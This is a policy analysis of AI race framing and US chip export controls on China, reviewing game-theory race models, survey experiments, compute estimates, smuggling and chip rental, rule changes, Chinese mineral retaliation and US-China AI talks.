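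An earlier CSET paper, *Mainframes*, found that outside the United States, the French and Russian governments were the institutions that most often used the competition frame to spur people to action. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in America and Europe. Company speakers described AI as a race in the same way every time, while campaigners and academics switched between many descriptions. That consistency may help explain why the industry's version spread.

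None of these counts separates CSET's contribution from everyone else's. A better method would be to search congressional hearings from 2017 onwards, note when each member first spoke of a race with China, and check whether that member or their witnesses had cited CSET by then. If most members spoke of a race before they cited CSET, or never cited it, the centre probably added little to the general idea. If many began soon after citing it, the case for its influence would be much stronger, especially if they repeated its figures.

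## What models and survey experiments say about rivalry and safety

People who warn against talk of an AI race assume that rivalry makes developers less careful. Game theorists have modeled when this would happen, and a few researchers have put volunteers into artificial races or shown them messages about the real one. These methods can isolate the effect of a single factor, such as hostility between rivals, but they don't measure CSET's effect.

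### Why rivals cut safety

The best-known model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), predates CSET. It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, Matheny's former employer, published the paper.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

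A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

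In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Hostility matters just as much as the number of teams. Halving enmity between the two teams lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

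Knowledge has a less obvious effect. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
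| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But a country can hardly stay ignorant of its own abilities for long, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they also know each other's capability, two strong teams will take risks too if they are close in capability. Publishing capabilities makes the race safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second and fourth.

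### The leader's margin against enmity

Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, so the leader's margin is 0.3. Enmity between them is 0.6.

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.3. The follower's expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.24 from letting the leader win. The leader therefore stops at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

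In general, the leader's safety level equals its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The next table applies this rule to invented effects of export controls and race talk.

| What happens | Margin | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls widen the margin | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Controls widen the margin and raise enmity equally | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% |
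| Race talk raises enmity | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Controls spur the follower to catch up, and raise enmity | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 70% |

In this model, controls make the race safer only if they widen the margin proportionally more than they raise enmity. Much of the argument over CSET's chip reports is about which effect is bigger. Khan's 2021 plan was designed to widen the margin. Geoffrey Miller was concerned about enmity when he complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the 2022 controls would signal to Beijing that it was in an arms race.

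Enmity here means how much a country expects to lose if the other one succeeds. The race-to-AGI narrative should therefore be more dangerous than the ordinary competition narrative, because a country that believes the winner will gain lasting dominance will see losing as a catastrophe. Most of CSET's reports did not include the claim that the winner would gain lasting dominance.

The rule also shows why accurate research on China can either calm or alarm readers. CSET found that Beijing was not spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, which suggested that the American lead was wider than officials feared and that they would have room for precautions. An equally accurate report that China is close behind has the opposite effect.

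### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose work Open Philanthropy helped to fund, added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They introduced "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a better score brings victory. If one country's score is 0.3 higher than its rival's, it wins about 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 2 and about 95% at 10.

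Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. It also changes the earlier result about information. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, knowing each other's capabilities makes countries safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and less safe above that. This knowledge helps when a weak country concludes that racing is pointless, but it does harm when two countries see that they are almost level and that a small sacrifice of safety could decide who wins.

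Their main historical case is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. An accurate count in 1958 might have slowed that build-up, and CSET's defenders credit it with this kind of service.

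Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of the opposite danger. The Soviet satellite was a real achievement, everyone could see it, and the United States was close behind, so publicity sped up the race. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about fast, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because countries come to believe that a small lead will be decisive. CSET's emphasis on computing power may have had a similar effect. CSET gave officials a clear account of how resources turn into better AI, and in the model that kind of clarity makes countries more willing to trade safety for speed. This would be a downside of the chip reports even if everything in them was correct.

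### The danger of a frustrated follower

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival countries that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, each country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. A disaster is the worst outcome for both.

In the draft's model, a wider gap can make the race more dangerous, whereas in Armstrong's it always makes the leader safer. A follower that is desperate to win and cannot wait is more dangerous than one that has caught up. In one of the draft's examples, a follower that deploys its best technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if the attempt gets that far. If it first catches up with the leader, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% risk.

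This happens only when enmity is high and the follower's existing technology gives it a real chance of winning. A weaker or less hostile follower waits, and then a gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues cite the American chip restrictions of 2022 as a reason for studying the subject, but they did not estimate which case applies to the United States and China. If China has good engineers and too few chips, it could be the capable, frustrated rival described in the draft. But if the restrictions leave China too far behind to compete, they reduce the danger.

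The draft suggests that other countries could sometimes lower the risk by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull further ahead. It argues that reducing enmity is the better approach, because in the model more enmity never makes a race safer.

Safety research can also backfire. In an example with low enmity, the two countries always deploy their most powerful technology if the chance of disaster in a single attempt is below about 17%, and both are more cautious if it is above about 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Much larger cuts would still help, as would small ones if the countries were bitter enemies who were going to deploy the technology anyway.

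### Whether a lead makes an agreement easier

Some models from 2026 come closer to the case for export controls. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's early progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of these ideas, so it needs 12 months to catch up. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

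In the model, if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking an agreement to pause would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, by giving the leader more time to notice a breach and respond. Some safety rules that bind only the leader raise the global risk in the model, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when AI is most dangerous.

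Gan's model supports the idea that a lead in computing power lets a country be more cautious. But the model fixes each country's gains and losses in advance, so withholding chips never makes the follower more hostile or less willing to sign an agreement, which is the main harm that critics of export controls expect.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a different use for a lead, in which the leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too big nor too small. This gives the leader a reason to keep some advantage, but not the largest possible one.

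*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leading country is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be and how sure anyone is that superintelligence is possible. When the countries are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the follower continues, and if both fear catastrophe enough, both pause.

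These decisions depend on what leaders believe. A think tank makes racing more likely if it exaggerates the prize, and a pause more likely if it explains the danger of losing control. CSET's publications could have done both. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but the paper acknowledges that there is currently limited room for such a pause.

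*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that rivalry reduces safety work to the bare minimum. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so the countries unsurprisingly neglect safety. *Against racing to AGI* objects to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. One of its reasons is that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

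### Testing race messages on the public

The most direct test of race messages dates back to June 2018, when YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned them to read one of three short articles or none. The first article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

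On average, people weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse. They also weakly agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The second article reduced support for military investment. The others changed little, and the nationalist article had no clear effect.

This is mild evidence that race rhetoric doesn't easily harden public opinion. But even the people who read no article had just been told that a race was beginning, so the experiment compares arguments about the race and can't isolate the effect of the idea itself. The respondents also answered more than four years before ChatGPT, when few of them had much reason to think about AI, and reading one short article is very different from hearing years of speeches and news stories.

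*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an experiment comparing different designs for the rules, people in both China and the United States preferred that governments, rather than firms, hold authority over AI. Public opinion in the two rival countries therefore seems compatible with safety rules. There still seems to be little direct evidence on how messages about an AI race affect support for regulation.

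None of this research tested policymakers, the people CSET writes for. They know more about China than most of the public, hear many competing arguments and have careers to protect. The survey by Cerny and Truex included people in think tanks, but it tested the effect of giving one's name rather than the effect of describing AI as a race. A useful experiment would give two groups of congressional staff the same facts about Chinese AI, presented to one group as evidence of a race and to the other as evidence of a shared risk, and then ask both about safety rules and talks with Beijing.

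### Watching people race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour instead of opinions. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

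The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, when one player made an unsafe choice, the odds that the other would make one in the next round rose by roughly 80%. If governments behave the same way, even a false report that a rival is cutting corners on safety could lead them to do the same.

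The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. It applied when both players had just chosen safely, but players who had just made an unsafe choice did not follow the same pattern. The researchers also did not randomly assign players to fall behind.

Every pair in the experiment was in a race, so it cannot show that people would have been safer without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in most of the models hurt everyone. The prospect of a shared disaster could make real governments more careful, because more is at stake, or less careful, because other countries bear part of the harm.

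### Domestic rivals and a leader in a hurry

Most of the models represent a country as one person with fixed aims. Real governments change their aims, partly because companies lobby them with warnings about China. A country could therefore widen its lead and still become less careful, if the same campaign that produced its chip controls also weakened its safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines whether a short-lived lead is worth giving up safety oversight, a trade-off that the leader in Armstrong's model never has to consider.

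The leading American companies also race each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and falls to about 4% under the rule. These figures are also illustrative. The model has no foreign rival, so a dangerous pace can arise in it without fear of China. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down too, but by less.

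In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar problem. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Withholding chips from China does not address this competition. It could leave more chips for competing American companies, though the effect on safety would depend on how they used the chips.

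In Armstrong's model, the leader uses its lead to improve safety because it would gain nothing by going faster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two firms earn more as their AI improves, and they risk a disaster only when AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If the risk is high enough, a firm in the lead moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger hidden lead before its rival responds.

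Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a lead makes caution possible, but the leader will be cautious only if it takes the danger seriously. Buchanan, for one, also wanted to use the American lead to speed up military adoption of AI.

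## What the export controls did to the American lead and to cooperation

After more than four years of export controls, the United States has a very large lead over China in computing power and a lead of about three or four months in the quality of publicly available models.

### A large lead in chips, a small one in models

Chinese companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have, so outsiders estimate the number from photographs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They estimated how much heat the site's cooling units could remove and used this to work out how much power the chips inside could use. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Using estimates of Huawei's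 sales, they concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

They measure computing power in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Horinger therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Given the uncertainty about Horinger alone, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

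Comparing two sites is weak evidence about the two countries, since China could have many smaller ones. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Total chip production also suggests that China is far behind. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In the full report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million. The estimate leaves out other Chinese firms that make AI chips.

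Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China has over 40% as much data-centre space and power as the United States, so chips are its scarcer input.

The gap between models is much narrower. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

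These figures compare published models, and American companies may have stronger ones in private. Benchmark scores also do not measure how many customers a company has enough chips to serve. But the change since 2023 is too large to blame on measurement. In June 2023, Chinese researchers told Toner and her co-authors that their own models were at least two or three years behind. Most of that gap closed while the chip controls were in force.

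That does not prove the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up completely. Raschka's series begins in May 2024, so it cannot show whether the trend changed when the controls began.

### Foreign chips in Chinese hands

The shortage of chips did not produce an equal shortage of good models, partly because Chinese developers kept using American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three ways they did this: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them in data centres just outside China, and training their own models on the output of American ones.

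AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips were smuggled into China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so this would be roughly a million chips if all of them were H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power.

China could legally rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China can remotely access foreign computing power equivalent to one million H100s in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

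| Computing power | H100-equivalents | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 million | Output in 2026 |
| Huawei | 880,000 | Output in 2026 |
| Foreign chips China rents | 1 million | Capacity in 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | One site |
| Horinger | 81,000 | One site |

The rented capacity alone exceeds everything Huawei will make this year, although this compares a total stock with one year's production. All of these estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how its rules are being evaded without a scheme requiring sellers to identify their customers.

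Even Huawei's own chips have relied on foreign parts. Its Ascend 910C used processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Without another supply, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

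### A blockade or a protected market

Supporters of the controls point to all this as proof that the controls work. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

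Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output. By a rough calculation, that would have given them 2.3 million more H100-equivalents, or 2.6 times what Huawei will make. A tenth is a cautious guess, because China supplied 24% of Nvidia's revenue when Khan wrote about the subject in 2021. Chinese companies recovered some of this computing power by smuggling and renting chips, but at a higher price and with more risk.

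Critics answer that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Its production of Ascend chips nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek now runs its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 for "substantial production traffic", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek has also published its inference code, so other companies can do the same. Customers find faults for Huawei to fix, which makes its next chip more attractive. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, but thinks this feedback could speed its progress.

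DeepSeek's success is in inference, which means using a finished model to answer users. Training a leading model is harder because thousands of chips must exchange data for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. DeepSeek's code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has not committed to Huawei.

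The two readings are compatible because controls can reduce China's computing power now and strengthen its chip industry later, which is what Matheny and Flynn warned a ban on chips alone would do. It is harder to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before that. In 2025 Chinese officials also helped protect the domestic market for Chinese chips by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 when Washington was willing to sell it.

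CSET's early reports seem to have held up best on equipment. The 2022 rule did not keep China out of advanced logic chips altogether. SMIC had made some 7 nm chips before the rule and now mass-produces them. But SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to be unable to go beyond roughly 5 nm before 2030. Nvidia's suppliers fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area. The limits on equipment and memory are therefore the main reason Huawei's protected market has not yet made it a serious competitor to Nvidia.

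### Reversals on chip sales

US export controls on China changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the October 2023 rule. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

The next change went much further. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. According to the Federal Register summary, officials would consider applications case by case instead of refusing them. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that the sale will not use up factory capacity they need, and that the customer has adequate security.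 An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

None of those conditions concerns whether the buyer develops AI safely, though Khan had suggested in 2021 that the allies use their control over chips to promote safe development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

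Other rules became tighter. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese developer could still rent chips from a foreign owner, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

The Commerce Department announced on 16 November that it would close this gap. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule covers overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the rule was issued on 19 November and that companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Lutnick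 will have wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

The rule resembles Khan's 2021 proposal on cloud computing, but a scandal at Nvidia more immediately explains its timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of the company days before, in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026) treats the rule as one of the scandal's repercussions.

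At the start of December 2026, Chinese companies can apply to buy H200s, cannot normally buy anything better, and will soon lose most of their access to rented chips. Parekh expects the American lead in models to grow to about nine months as a result. Whether it does will be a fairer test of the controls than the past four years were, because until now developers could get round them by renting chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Chinese labs may respond by training at home and serving customers from abroad.

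### Was the lead used for safety?

Buchanan's best defence of the controls was that they gave the United States more time. A country uses that time for safety when its developers hold back a finished system for more testing, when its government makes them do so, or when it gives up some of its advantage in return for a commitment from its rival. The lead should also be part of the reason for the decision, since companies delay products for many other reasons.

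The clearest delay was OpenAI's with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment. That work began before the October 2022 export controls, so the delay can't be counted as an effect of the controls. But since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to American rivals, which worry OpenAI most, as well as Chinese ones, so OpenAI could still invoke it even with a lead over China.

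Besides issuing the 2023 executive order, the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute, which made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. The Trump administration revoked the order and removed "safety" from the institute's name. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but a state government does not decide how the country uses its lead over China.

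Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump, when asked about regulating advanced AI at the September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, said he would "leave it exactly where it is". He had already rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk supported that month. The public request from industry leaders gave the US government an unusually good opportunity to use its lead to proceed more cautiously.

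The record offers little support for the claim that the export controls improved safety. Some precautions appeared while America was ahead, but there is no good evidence that they depended on the lead, and most did not slow anyone down. American companies might have been even less careful if a Chinese competitor had been level with them.

A lead of 93 days also gives American developers time for a careful round of tests, but not much more. If they all paused for six months and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit. Chinese progress would probably slow as well, because Chinese developers learn from American models, and having less computing power would make it harder for them to pull away.

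### Minerals and retaliation

China restricted exports of minerals, a response that Khan had foreseen but thought unlikely to be drastic. Its moves followed different American decisions.

| Date | What China did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | New Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
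| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths | Trump's tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Announced much wider controls on rare earths | An American rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, ten days earlier |

China's December 2024 ban is the best evidence that chip controls caused retaliation, because it came the day after new US controls and applied only to the United States. The April 2025 measure was clearly a response to tariffs. Japan had accused China of cutting off rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, so the chip controls did not give Beijing the idea of restricting mineral exports.

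The October 2025 measure made Washington retreat. Under a truce between Trump and Xi, China suspended its new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. The American suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless the government extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Because China now has a chokepoint of its own, American officials considering a new chip rule have to weigh the risk that China might restrict magnet exports in response. That makes controls less dependable than Khan and Flynn's plan assumed.

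### Talks during the chip controls

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The only round held before Biden left office was in Geneva in May 2024. Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on the technology.

That complaint is direct evidence that the controls got in the way, but it does not show that they prevented an agreement, because the two sides also wanted to discuss different things. Disputes over Taiwan did more visible damage to other talks. China suspended military and climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and two months before the chip controls. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

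In November 2024, more than two years after the export controls began, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle without inspections, and neither country had said it wanted to let AI make those decisions. But it addressed the kind of accident that Danzig had warned about.

Contacts increased in 2026. After the plan for a safety protocol in May, the September summit in Washington produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House told Berkowitz, for *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI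 safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed they preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

None of this bound either government. Mills reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while the American trade representative said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments". Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

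The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) had noted the awkward timing, but the leaders still agreed to keep their trade truce. Chip controls therefore do not make talks impossible. Treasury Secretary Bessent made the stronger claim in May that China was willing to discuss safety because America was ahead. Other explanations fit the same events at least as well. AI had become far more capable by 2026, and both leaders wanted a trade deal and were already meeting regularly. Testing Bessent's claim would require Chinese records of why Xi agreed.

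### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. Khan's plan for joint controls on chipmaking equipment was similar, but it covered one industry and needed only a few countries.

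CoCom's controls leaked too. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The smuggled chipmaking machines in Khan's report are another example. The Soviet chip industry still lagged years behind, so leaky controls can hold back a rival that has few other sources.

CoCom, the Cold War system of Western export controls, is a poor guide to how long chip controls will keep China behind, because China has advantages the Soviet Union lacked. Soviet computer makers copied IBM's machines and sold them to a planned economy with little competition. Huawei sells to private companies that compete with American developers and report problems with its chips. China also supplies minerals that the West needs, whereas the Soviet Union had no comparable hold over the American electronics industry.

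CoCom's history is more encouraging about cooperation. While CoCom was operating, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, agreed on rules to prevent naval incidents in 1972 and signed a series of nuclear arms treaties. Withholding technology did not stop them from working together to avoid a war. But the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons and each side was giving up something the other also had. American chip controls are meant to stop China from catching up in AI, so Beijing may accept a hotline long before it accepts limits that would preserve America's lead.
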